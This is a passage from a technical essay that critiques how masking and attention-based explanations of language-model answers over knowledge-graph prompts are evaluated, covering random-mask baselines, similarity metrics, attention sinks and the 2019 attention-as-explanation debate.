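| Random nodes and edges, first mask | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Random nodes and edges, second mask | 2 | 5 | 0.22 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Random nodes and edges, type-matched | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

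The original answer has four tools, so an answer that keeps $k$ of them and adds $n$ new names has a Jaccard similarity of

$$J = \frac{k}{4+n}$$

This gives a Jaccard similarity of 1/10 for the counterfactual graph and 1/7 for high-attention removal. Hisat2 is the only original tool left in either answer. The scores differ only because the counterfactual answer has six new names and the high-attention answer has three.

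Some of the new names are also reasonable substitutes. Four of the fine-tuned model's answers omit Scallop, but all four include StringTie, the other transcript assembler. Part of what Wang and colleagues call a semantic shift is therefore a change of program for the same step.

The random masks had more than a marginal effect. Their average Jaccard similarity is 0.47, meaning that on average slightly less than half of the names found in either the original or the new answer appear in both. Two of the eight masks score 0.20 and 0.22, closer to the counterfactual graph's score than to the random average. Wang and colleagues define edit distance on the lists of tools in the output, so a high value means that the answer changed, yet they cite high values as evidence that random masks disturb structure.

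Edit distance doesn't separate the counterfactual graph from the random masks either, because three of the eight random masks also reach a distance of 6. Four random masks have a prefix overlap of 0, and two more match the counterfactual graph's 0.25.

High-attention removal also scores 0 on prefix overlap. This contradicts the claim that it is weaker on every measure, unless Wang and colleagues left NCBI out of this measure but counted it in the other. Prefix overlap deserves little weight, because having NCBI at the front of a list reduces it to 0. The counterfactual graph then leads on only one of the three measures, Jaccard similarity.

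Even that lead depends on whether capitalization counts when comparing names. The first random edge mask produced an answer containing "HISAT2" rather than "Hisat2". A case-sensitive comparison would score that answer 1/11, or 0.09, below the counterfactual graph's 0.10.

For the untuned model, the counterfactual graph scores 0.40, the same as high-attention removal, low-attention removal and one of the random edge masks.

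The two models differ mainly in the names they add. Across the eleven edited graphs, the untuned model's answers keep 27 original tools and add 7 names, six of which are NCBI. The fine-tuned model's answers keep 26 and add 31. Fine-tuning therefore made the model much more likely to add names when the graph was damaged, which lowered the Jaccard similarity for seven of the eleven edits. The largest drop, from 0.40 to 0.10, was on the counterfactual graph.

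### What eight random masks can establish

The counterfactual graph and high-attention removal both have a lower Jaccard similarity than all eight random masks, so the randomization test gives each $p = 1/9$, or about 0.11. Neither result is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the test doesn't distinguish the trained mask from the simple heuristic. For the counterfactual graph, $p$ is 4/9 on edit distance and 7/9 on prefix overlap.

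Pooling the eight masks also overstates the evidence, because they remove different kinds of elements. If the counterfactual mask removes both nodes and edges, only one random mask matches it in both operation and node type. That mask scored 0.38, and with a single random draw the p-value can't be below 1/2.

Drawing more masks on this graph would not solve the problem, because four tools allow only six pairs and four sets of three. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/6 if the counterfactual mask removes two tools and 1/4 if it removes three. Varying which files the mask removes would produce more masks but no more combinations of tools, and the score counts only tools.

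Testing on more graphs would help. An uninformative mask would have a 1/36 chance (about 0.03) of ranking first among six on two independent pipelines, and a 1/64 chance (about 0.02) of ranking first among four on three. Real tests would need more pipelines than this because short lists often produce ties, such as the untuned model's four scores of 0.40.

### Copying from the prompt

A tool may disappear from the answer simply because the model can no longer copy its name from the prompt. The untuned model's answers fit this explanation well, since 33 of the 34 names they contain across the eleven edited graphs come from the original pipeline.

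The untuned model names Samtools and Gffcompare after high-attention removal, and Hisat2 and Scallop after low-attention removal. Together the two answers cover all four tools without overlap, as they would if each mask deleted two tools and the model listed the other two. With the counterfactual graph, the model names Hisat2 and Gffcompare, which suggests that the mask deleted Samtools and Scallop. All three answers also include NCBI, so each has a Jaccard similarity of 2/5. If the model is copying the tools that remain, deleting any two would give the same score.

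This reconstruction conflicts with the preprint's text, which lists Scallop, Samtools and Gffcompare as removed nodes. If the counterfactual mask had removed three tools, each matched attention mask should have left only one, yet the untuned model's output includes two in both cases. The reconstruction also has a problem, because the untuned model's output includes three original tools after the type-matched random node mask. Either that mask removed only one tool or the model produced a name that was missing from the prompt. The edited prompts would settle the question.

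Copying explains less of the fine-tuned model's behaviour. If the reconstruction is right, the counterfactual prompt still contained Hisat2 and Gffcompare, but the fine-tuned model named only Hisat2. The high-attention prompt still contained Samtools and Gffcompare, but the model named neither, although it named the deleted Hisat2.

If the model stops repeating a tool that is still in the prompt, that is better evidence that it depends on the rest of the graph. An investigator could measure this by counting only the tools that remain after the edit. The reconstructed masks each leave two tools, of which the fine-tuned model repeats one with the counterfactual graph, neither after high-attention removal and both after low-attention removal. By this measure, high-attention removal had the strongest effect of the three. Two tools per graph are too few for a conclusion, but the same count would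 work on a larger set of pipelines.

### Attention weights and adapter shifts

Wang and colleagues also report that the tools they list as removed received little attention, with average weights of 0.0015 for Scallop and Samtools and 0.001 for Gffcompare. They conclude that attention weights can be low for components that matter to the model.

This argument assumes that the removed tools matter, but the mask selected them by word overlap, which is not evidence that the model relies on them. Low-attention removal tests the claim more directly, and its result counts against it. For the fine-tuned model, removing the most-attended nodes reduced Jaccard similarity to 0.14, while removing the least-attended nodes reduced it only to 0.40. This is weak evidence that attention did identify something relevant, since there was only one answer for each condition.

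The second piece of evidence is what Wang and colleagues call the adapter shift. They multiply a tool name's embedding by the matrices that LoRA added to the model and measure the length of the resulting vector. Scallop has the largest shift at 0.0102, followed by Gffcompare at 0.0041 and Samtools at 0.0031. They point out that the fine-tuning data centre on workflows with Scallop, which could produce a large shift whether or not the model relies on Scallop in this prompt.

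### One answer per graph

Wang and colleagues print one answer for each model and graph and report no repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference between 0.10 and 0.14, or between either figure and the random masks, would remain if the model answered again.

This model's answers can vary even at settings that should make them repeatable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the model without the fine-tuning and had it always select the most probable next token. They repeated each test on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of prompts handled together). Across these combinations, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points at one common 16-bit precision and 6.0 points at another.

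Rounding causes the variation. The order in which a processor adds numbers slightly changes the result, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first. The rest of the answer then continues from a different token. At 32-bit precision, the variation nearly disappeared.

Lists of tools may vary less than the mathematics answers, which involve long chains of reasoning, but a single different tool noticeably changes the Jaccard similarity between lists of four to seven names. NVIDIA recommends running several tests of this model and averaging the results in its developer reference page, *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*. DeepSeek generated 64 responses to each question for its benchmarks that involve random sampling, according to the documentation that Unsloth reproduces. Collecting ten answers for each of the eleven edited graphs and the original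 would take 120 runs per model, and would show whether answers differ more between prompts than between runs of the same prompt.

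## Why do random edits change the output without a consistent effect on its meaning?

Wang, Chen and Kabir concluded that random masks change the list of tools without any coherent relation between the edit and its effect. The answers they printed do vary widely, from nearly the original list to one with six new names. But testing their conclusion requires a definition of "coherent".

A kind of edit has a coherent effect if it moves the output in a consistent, predictable direction. For example, deleting "not" from unfavourable film reviews should usually make a model's verdict more positive. Deleting every third word may change the verdict just as often, but make it more positive for some reviews and more negative for others.

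One simple measure of coherence needs only a signed score for the output, such as the probability of a positive verdict. If $d_m$ is the change in that score after edit $m$, then

$$C = \frac{\left|\sum_m d_m\right|}{\sum_m |d_m|}$$

is 1 when every change has the same sign and 0 when the changes cancel out. Changes of −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2 give $C = 1$. Changes of −0.3, +0.4 and −0.2 have the same sizes but give only 0.11.

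$C$ is always 1 for a single edit that changes the score, so one edit cannot show that an effect is coherent. Wang, Chen and Kabir tested one counterfactual graph. Its effect may well be coherent, but to show that, they would have to train masks on several pipelines and find the same kind of change each time.

### Hitting or missing what the answer needs

Random masking selects what to remove regardless of what the answer depends on, so it removes something essential only by chance. Suppose a graph has ten nodes, the answer depends on two of them, and a mask removes three. There are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ such masks. Both essential nodes survive in $\binom{8}{3} = 56$, exactly one survives in another 56, and neither survives in the remaining 8.

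If losing either essential node ruins the answer, 47% of the 120 masks do no damage and the other 53% ruin it. The average damage is then 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though each mask scores either 0 or 1.

These odds depend mainly on the share of the graph the mask removes. With two essential nodes among fifty, a mask of three nodes leaves both in place 88% of the time, so random masks of that size would look almost harmless. A mask of fifteen nodes, again 30% of the graph, leaves both in place 49% of the time.

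Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, used 125 questions about entities in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Each prompt contained about 50 triples, which are facts written as a subject, a relation and an object. Some triples form the answer path, the facts that a database query passes through to reach the answer. The rest are true facts about nearby entities. The study measured the two extremes, edits that miss the answer path entirely and edits that affect all of it. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that the model gave, and runs from 0 to 1.

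For the clean miss, Canedo kept the answer path and replaced a growing share of the other triples with facts from an unrelated question:

| Share of off-path triples replaced | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.579 |
| 25% | 0.584 |
| 50% | 0.583 |
| 100% | 0.583 |

The 95% interval for the change from the first row to the last runs from −0.019 to +0.031. A model that already knows the answer may ignore the graph, which could have hidden a real effect. But the change was also small (+0.015) on the 48 questions the models could not answer unaided, with a wider interval of −0.035 to +0.066.

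Canedo replaced triples in this experiment, but a second experiment deleted them, as a mask does. On 77 questions, F1 was 0.730 with 50 triples, 0.737 with 25 and 0.752 with only the answer path, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

To perturb the graph completely, Canedo replaced it with the graph for another question. With a strict prompt to use only the facts provided, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005. With a permissive prompt that also allowed the model's own knowledge, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231.

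Most random masks fall between these extremes. The answer path averages 23 of the 50 triples, so three triples chosen at random from an average prompt would all fall outside it only about 15% of the time. Canedo did not test the loss of part of the path, and some of the path's triples may be unnecessary.

In *CARAT* (2026), a test of language models on materials science, deleting one block of links from a graph prompt lowered accuracy on one task by 2.2 percentage points. Deleting the block that carried the element labels of neighbouring nodes lowered it by 45.6 points, to 25.1%. Deleting one of these two blocks at random would therefore have either a small effect or a very large one.

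*MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of removing 30% of the edges from the graphs behind 1,050 questions. Random removal lowered the F1 of four ordinary language models by 5.4 to 11.1 points out of 100. Removing edges at or near the answer lowered it by 13.3 to 21.3 points. Removing edges that were around the entities named in the question but did not touch the answer had a smaller effect, from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 3.0. This may be partly because that method stops when it runs out of suitable edges, so it may have removed fewer than the others.

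The figures for random masking are averages over masks that removed different mixtures of these edges. The average effect is quite predictable, since all four models lost accuracy, but you can't use it to predict how one random mask will affect one question.

Redundant facts make the outcome even harder to predict, because whether a node is essential then depends on what else the mask has removed. In the ten-node example, 36 of the 120 possible three-node masks remove any given node. If either of two nodes is enough for the answer, only the 8 masks that remove both do damage.

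Wang, Dong and colleagues found that randomly removing edges lowered scores by 12.6 points on their smallest graphs and 2.9 on their largest, although the share of edges removed was about the same. Larger graphs probably offer more routes to the answer. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a question-answering system did not fall steadily as its graph lost more triples, and suggests that the result depends on which triples are removed and which alternative paths remain.

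Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) found redundancy in a task with longer answers in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*. They asked language models to propose solutions to 100 problems in battery science, each with a graph of 15 to 18 triples. As they kept more triples, even random selections nearly reproduced the answers from the full graph. They also tried selecting triples by wording and by the shape of the graph, and no method was best for every model and size. On such graphs, an explanation could identify a good set of triples and still do little better than a random selection.

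### Filling gaps from memory

When a mask removes a fact that the model learned in training, the model may still supply it from memory. The clearest evidence comes from Canedo's permissive prompt with the wrong graph, where F1 was 0.551 on questions the model could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. The average of 0.231 therefore combines two very different outcomes of the same edit.

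The wording of the prompt affects how much a model draws on memory. When Canedo supplied no facts, F1 was 0.035 if the prompt required an answer from the provided facts and 0.299 if it allowed the model to answer from memory. A random mask may therefore appear much more destructive under one instruction than under another, even with the same model and graph.

Models also differ in how they respond to the same edit. GPT-5 scored 0.334 with no graph and 0.387 with a wrong one, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027 with a wrong one. The no-graph prompt was worded differently, which could explain GPT-5's apparent gain. That is a weaker explanation for the difference between models, because they all received the same two prompts.

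On the transcript pipeline, a model trained on bioinformatics tools can fill a gap by restoring the missing tool, which leaves the meaning of the answer intact. It can also substitute another tool, as when it named StringTie instead of Scallop, which may change the meaning only slightly. Or it can add tools from other pipelines, which can produce a different workflow. The result depends on what the model learned in training about the missing text, and a random mask removes different text each time.

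An answer from memory can also be plausible without reflecting the graph. Sourav and colleagues found that models given no graph still reproduced a substantial part of its content. A materials scientist then rated answers to five problems from 1 to 5, without knowing which had used a graph. Answers without a graph averaged 3.8 for plausibility and 2.0 for faithfulness to the supplied evidence. Answers with the full graph averaged 4.0 and 4.2. With one rater and five problems, these figures are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a model can write a reasonable answer without the evidence.

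### Inputs unlike the training data

A mask can also produce an out-of-distribution input, such as a graph cut in two or a sentence with no object. The model's response may then depend on arbitrary effects of its training as well as on the information removed.

Like Sundararajan and colleagues, Sara Hooker and colleagues had argued that performance may drop after a deletion because the input is unfamiliar, not because information is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, considered this argument too weak. They replied that the cause is clear for one trained model, because the investigator replaced some features and the prediction changed. They reasoned that a model trained differently, so that the altered input was familiar, would be a different model.

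Hase, Xie and Bansal argue that someone who reads that a word was important assumes the model learned from its training data to treat the word as evidence. On inputs unlike the training data, however, the prediction also depends on the model's initial tendencies and its random starting parameters. An explanation built from such predictions therefore doesn't describe what readers think it describes. Hase et al. call it "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg.

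They illustrate this with a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the investigator replaces it with a mask token and records the change in the prediction. Because each input is a single word, the altered input is always the mask token alone, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose the model gives "good" a 0.90 probability of being positive. If its starting parameters happen to give the mask token 0.50, the importance of "good" is 0.40. If they happen to give it 0.80, the importance is 0.10, although both versions learned the same thing about the word.

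Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removing tokens matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and the closely related RoBERTa from different random starting points. They then randomly selected 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and applied five removal methods to the same selections. For BERT on film reviews, replacing the tokens' embeddings with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than replacing the tokens with a mask token. Both methods removed the same information, so the filler must have caused the difference.

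Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, familiarizes the model with incomplete inputs by adding a copy of every training example with the same label and between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed at random. This raised accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods they retrained for. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

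Retraining also changed the scores for explanations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best selections from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points with ordinary models and 31.6 with the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort the scores. That is probably part of the reason, but the new training also rewards a model for reaching the right answer with most of the text missing. The retrained model may therefore depend less on any one group of words. If so, the lower score is correct for that model and is weak evidence about the ordinary one.

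The remedy is hard to apply to today's large language models because retraining one is expensive, and impossible for an outsider who can only send it prompts. Rezaee and colleagues accept that masked prompts can shift the distribution of inputs, but they adjust a small surrogate model instead. They train it to predict which prompts and answers belong together, and at intervals they also train it on the language model's answers to masked prompts. They found this periodic step optional on standard benchmarks. It adapts the surrogate to incomplete prompts but leaves the language model unchanged, so any odd behaviour in the language model's answers remains.

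Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the problem by removing only a few parts of the prompt at a time, which keeps the altered prompts close to the original.

It is unclear how much an incomplete graph differs from a large language model's training data, which probably includes many partial lists and broken tables. Canedo's results suggest that some disorder does little harm. Scattering the triples of the answer path at random through the prompt, instead of listing them together, changed F1 by only 0.006 over 3,000 trials. But each triple was still a complete statement, and Canedo did not test the effect of deleting a name from the middle of one.

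### Measures that lose the direction

Some of the apparent incoherence comes from the scoring. Edit distance, for instance, is 1 whether the answer drops Scallop, replaces it with StringTie or puts the database name before the list. Random masks can therefore produce a large, stable average edit distance even when the answers have nothing else in common.

Measures of meaning can also miss the direction of a change. Sourav and colleagues turn each answer into an embedding and subtract the cosine similarity of two embeddings from 1. This measures how far an answer has moved from the original, but two answers at the same distance may have moved in opposite directions.

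Averaging a signed score causes the reverse problem, because opposite changes cancel out. In experiments by Wang, Dong and colleagues, removing the edges near the answer lowered the score of NuTrea, a model trained specifically to answer questions from graphs, by 12.2 points. Removing the edges around the entities in the question raised it by 9.9 points, perhaps because those edges had interfered with finding the answer. An equal mix of these two results would give an average loss of 1.15 points, and random removal lowered the score by 1.9 points. The close agreement may be a coincidence, because random masks also remove other edges, and in other proportions. Still, an average loss of 1.9 points clearly doesn't show that the graph has little effect on the model's answers.

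The same random masks can seem to disrupt the output's structure but have little effect on its meaning, because an unsigned measure such as edit distance adds up every change, while signed changes in meaning may average close to zero. Reporting the full spread of signed scores would avoid both problems.

Scoring answers more leniently does not always change the results much. Wang, Dong and colleagues rescored the four ordinary language models with a measure that accepts different wordings of the same answer. No average loss moved by more than 1.0 point, and removing edges near the answer still did the most damage. But their questions have short factual answers. For a list of tools, accepting StringTie as a substitute for Scallop could make a larger difference.

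Answers also vary from run to run, but this variation was small where researchers measured it. Sourav and colleagues generated repeated answers to some of their problems and counted how many of the graph's entities each answer mentioned. This count varied about 18 times as much between graph conditions as between runs for Llama-3.1-70B, and about 15 times as much for Mistral-7B.

### Many random masks can recover each node's effect

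LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known explanation methods, are a serious objection to any general claim that random edits are uninformative, because neither could work if random edits had no systematic relation to the output. LIME fits a linear model to the scores from many random masks. SHAP gives each part of the input its average effect over the orders in which the parts could be added, usually estimated from a random sample.

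A graph with three nodes, A, B and C, illustrates why they can. Let $z$ be 1 if a node stays and 0 if the mask removes it, and let the score $S$ be the similarity between the new answer and the original. The linear model is

$$S = b + w_A z_A + w_B z_B + w_C z_C$$

where $b$ is the score with every node removed and each $w$ is the effect of keeping one node. Suppose the true values are $b = 0.1$, $w_A = 0.6$, $w_B = 0.3$ and $w_C = 0$, and that each new answer adds a little noise. The eight possible masks might then give these invented scores:

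| A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | kept | 1.00 |
| kept | kept | removed | 0.95 |
| kept | removed | kept | 0.75 |
| kept | removed | removed | 0.65 |
| removed | kept | kept | 0.35 |
| removed | kept | removed | 0.45 |
| removed | removed | kept | 0.15 |
| removed | removed | removed | 0.10 |

An investigator who tried only the mask that removes both A and B would see the score fall by 0.85, but couldn't tell how much of the fall was due to A and how much to B.

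With all eight masks, the investigator can compare averages. The four masks that keep A score 0.8375 on average and the four that remove it score 0.2625, so the estimated effect of A is 0.575. The same calculation gives 0.275 for B and 0.025 for C. These are the coefficients an ordinary regression would give, and they are close to the true values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. A random sample of masks is less balanced than this complete set, but the regression adjusts for the imbalance, and its estimates improve as the sample grows.

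A random baseline usually keeps only the scores and discards the record of which nodes each mask removed. This groups together edits that have nothing in common except their size, such as three nodes removed at random. Edits that all remove node A share a specific change, so their effect can be coherent. A regression that uses the record can therefore find a consistent effect for each node, even when the individual masks look incoherent as a baseline.

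Hase and colleagues also used random masking as a search method, trying many random selections of tokens and keeping the best one. The search was typically limited to 1,000 passes through the model. Its selections preserved the model's prediction better than LIME's in nine of ten comparisons. However, the search had an advantage because it chose selections by the same score used to evaluate them. LIME did better on comprehensiveness in seven of ten comparisons, although the search also optimized that score directly.

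Linear regression, however, assumes that the effects of the nodes add up, which is false when nodes are redundant. If the answer survives whenever either A or B remains, regression over the eight masks gives each of them an effect of 0.5, yet removing A alone doesn't change the answer. The coefficient is correct as an average over masks but wrong as a prediction for that edit. Broken inputs also remain unfamiliar to the model, and if they distort its output in a consistent direction, the estimates include that distortion.

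The score also has to preserve the direction of the change. A regression on Jaccard similarity can show that a node affects the list of tools, but not which tools it adds or removes. An investigator could instead run one regression per tool, scoring each answer 1 if it names the tool and 0 otherwise. This would show, for example, whether removing the sorted alignments makes the model drop Scallop or add StringTie.

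Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that 5 to 10 masks per part can give good results, which would be 50 to 100 masks for the ten nodes of the simplified transcript pipeline. Wang, Chen and Kabir tested eight random masks, which are too few to separate the effects of ten nodes even without noise, because the linear model has eleven unknowns.

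## What does a high attention weight pick out?

High-attention removal avoids the many model runs that a regression over random masks needs. But the model computes millions of attention weights for one answer, and none of them is itself a node's score, so the investigator has to turn them into one score per node. Different ways of doing this can rank the same nodes differently.

### From attention weights to node scores

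At each position in the text, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. While the model processes position $i$, the head gives position $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_w / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The division makes the weights add up to 1. The sum stops at $i$ because a model that writes from left to right cannot use later text. The head then outputs $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, the values added together in proportion to their weights.

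A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. A weight of 0.5 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2.

Llama 3.1 8B, from which DeepSeek made the model in the transcript example, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in all. A 300-token prompt and a 20-token answer produce more than six million attention weights from answer tokens to prompt tokens.

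Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, average these weights to obtain node scores. If $T_e$ is the set of tokens in the name of node $e$, and $A$ is the set of answer tokens, the node's score in layer $l$ and head $h$ is

$$\alpha_{e,l,h} = \frac{1}{|T_e|\,|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{t \in T_e} \alpha_{a,t,l,h}$$

Zhu and colleagues keep a separate score for every head and pass the scores to a second network, which estimates whether the answer contains a false statement. High-attention removal needs a single number per node, so the investigator must also combine the scores across heads.

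Averaging attention weights over heads can hide a head that concentrates on one node. If one head out of 1,024 gives a node a weight of 0.40 and the others give it zero, the node's average is about 0.0004. A node that receives 0.001 from every head ranks above it, although no head concentrates on that node. Ranking nodes by their largest weight instead of their average reverses the order.

The choice between averaging and summing over the tokens of a name can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits two names from the pipeline like this:

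| Name | Weights of its tokens | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop | 0.005, 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.009 |
| Gffcompare | 0.004, 0.003, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.0030 | 0.012 |

Scallop ranks first by average attention weight per token, and Gffcompare ranks first by total weight. Totals favour long names, and also well-connected nodes if the text repeats a node's name for each of its edges. Averages can penalize a long name when only one of its tokens receives much weight.

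The investigator must also decide which positions to measure attention from. In *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to classify nodes in graphs, with each node given to the model as a single embedding. Attention between nodes depended mostly on their order in the list, rising sharply for the last nodes, and the central node ranked well below others. Attention from the surrounding text to the nodes followed the graph more closely, with the central node's direct neighbours receiving more than the nodes around them. Ranking nodes by the attention they receive from other nodes could therefore select quite different ones from ranking them by the attention they receive from the text.

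### Attention sinks

In most language models, the largest attention weights go to a token with little or no content, usually the first one in the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes sinks to the rule that a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head, the weight has to go to some token, and the first one is always available.

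Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the attention heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. These were 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. In the 8B model, the first token therefore received at least about 37% of all attention.

They argue that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Every layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the representations can become too similar to be useful. A head can avoid adding to the mixing by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so that it outputs almost nothing.

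One head in Gemma 7B fits this account well. It responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its attention weight on the first token, which has the smallest value vector of any token in the example. In another test, the effect of replacing a single word, such as "greatest" with "best", spread much further through the model when the input lacked the usual start-of-text marker.

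The cause of attention sinks is not settled. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) emphasizes that the first token has no earlier text to draw on, so attention never updates it with information from other tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists work that traces sinks to extremely large values in a few of a token's dimensions. This could explain how sinks form, while the account of Barbero and colleagues explains why training favours them. *BOS Summary* also cites an analysis in which the sink carries information about the whole input and influences the output, which would mean that a sink isn't always a way of doing nothing.

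Sinks can make high-attention removal look successful for the wrong reason. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a marker that always came first, then removed it. The prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. The marker carries no information about the subject of the text, so the loss rose because of the marker's role in the model's computation. An investigator can exclude the marker, but in models trained without one, the sink formed at whatever token came first. If that token belongs to a node's name, the node may rank highly only because its name begins the text.

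Sinks also affect which weights count as low. Suppose a sink takes 60% of the attention in a prompt of 401 tokens. The other 400 tokens then receive 0.001 each on average, so the weights of 0.001 to 0.0015 that Wang, Chen and Kabir reported for three pipeline tools would be at or above that average.

### Position and delimiters

Writing a graph as text puts its nodes in an order. Vajda (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, points out that this order is arbitrary but affects the output. His modified model restarts position numbering at each node and uses the edges directly. On a task of finding information in a graph, its accuracy stayed level as the text grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, while the accuracy of a model trained the same way on plain text collapsed.

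This result concerns accuracy, not attention weights. But together with the rise that Guan and colleagues found for the last nodes in a list, it is a good reason not to trust a ranking from a single order. An investigator can write the same edges in several random orders and average each node's score over them. A node that ranks highly only when it comes last would then fall in the ranking.

The commas, arrows, brackets and line breaks that separate facts in a written graph can also receive large attention weights. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, mention earlier research on heads that repeatedly attend to special markers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) discusses diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Their attention sinks move between passes and often fall on mask tokens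 or white space. This may not apply to left-to-right models, whose sinks are more stable.

A tokenizer may join a space or bracket to the start of a node's name, so that part of the node's score reflects the delimiter. Two equally important nodes can then score differently because a bracket precedes only one of them.

### What models attend to in a graph

Li and colleagues tested whether attention goes to the relevant part of a graph written as text. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat 5,000 questions about films, each with a list of triples. The core triples were those on the shortest paths between the entity in the question and the correct answer. For each answer, they computed the total attention weight on the core triples minus the total on the rest, averaged over all layers, heads and answer tokens.

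The median difference was 0.727. If the two groups share all the attention, as the formula assumes, about 86% of it went to the core triples. This suggests that attention can pick out the facts that connect a question to its answer. The exact share is less certain because the formula does not account separately for attention to the first token or the other text in the prompt.

The same measure is a weak predictor of whether the answer is right. Li and colleagues report that false answers tended to have more concentrated attention, but the correlation was only 0.05 in magnitude and was statistically significant because the sample was so large. They also measured how closely the model's internal representation of its answer matched the supporting triples. Among answers with a poor match, 10.9% were false when attention was concentrated on the core and 22.2% when it was spread more widely. In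 this group, then, concentrated attention went with fewer false answers, the reverse of the overall correlation.

Guan and colleagues tested whether their model used the edges by exchanging the neighbours of different nodes. Accuracy barely changed on two of four datasets, for instance from 78.6% to 78.5% on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles. It fell by 1.7 points on a third dataset and 5.1 on the fourth. Training had increased the attention from neighbours to the central node on the third dataset, where heavier shuffling lowered accuracy further, but had reduced it on datasets where the model made little use of the edges. Attention therefore seems to reflect how much the model uses the edges to some extent, although four datasets are few.

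Other signs of importance inside a model may not agree with attention. In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two models that receive a graph as a sequence of special tokens. They removed either the two tokens with the most extreme internal values or two random tokens from the rest. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, the accuracy of one model, LLaGA, fell from 88.4% to 88.0% without the extreme tokens and to 80.5% without the random ones.

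In LLaGA, the two most extreme tokens were always padding, which fills empty places when a node has too few neighbours, so removing them unsurprisingly did little harm. Zhang and colleagues chose the tokens by their internal values, and these tokens did not always receive the most attention, so the result is not direct evidence against high-attention removal. It does show that a plausible measure of importance can do worse than chance.

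### The dispute of 2019

The argument about whether attention explains a model's output began with much simpler models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and then combine the results with a single layer of attention. They compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, and found that the rankings generally agreed only weakly. They then searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They argued that the original weights can't be the reason for a prediction if such different weights lead to the same one.

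In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and compared the change in the output with the change from zeroing a randomly chosen weight. The highest weight usually had the larger effect, but the effect was often small. They also zeroed weights one after another until the model's decision changed. This usually took more removals when they ordered the weights by size than when they used an order based on gradients.

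In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input, even though a network learns its attention together with all its other parameters. They instead trained whole new models to give the same predictions with different attention. They also replaced the learned weights with equal ones and found that accuracy barely fell on some tasks, so those tasks can't show whether attention is a good explanation. In their view, attention could still be one explanation even if others were possible.

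Later work sometimes simplifies this exchange. Li, Han and colleagues cite all three papers for the claim that attention weights are not faithful explanations, but Wiegreffe and Pinter argued against such a general conclusion.

Neither side's results transfer directly to today's models. The networks of 2019 had only one attention layer and typically one weight per word, so researchers didn't face most of the choices involved in combining 1,024 heads. Serrano and Smith's comparison is still a good design, but repeating it on a large language model requires a clear definition of "highest".

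### Setting a weight to zero and deleting a token

Serrano and Smith changed attention weights without changing the text, whereas high-attention removal deletes tokens from the text. These interventions can have different effects even when they target the same token.

Setting one attention weight to zero and rescaling the rest gives the other tokens more influence. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Zeroing an attention sink's weight of 0.8 makes every other weight five times as large. Information from the token whose weight was removed can still reach the output through other heads, or through later tokens whose representations already contain it.

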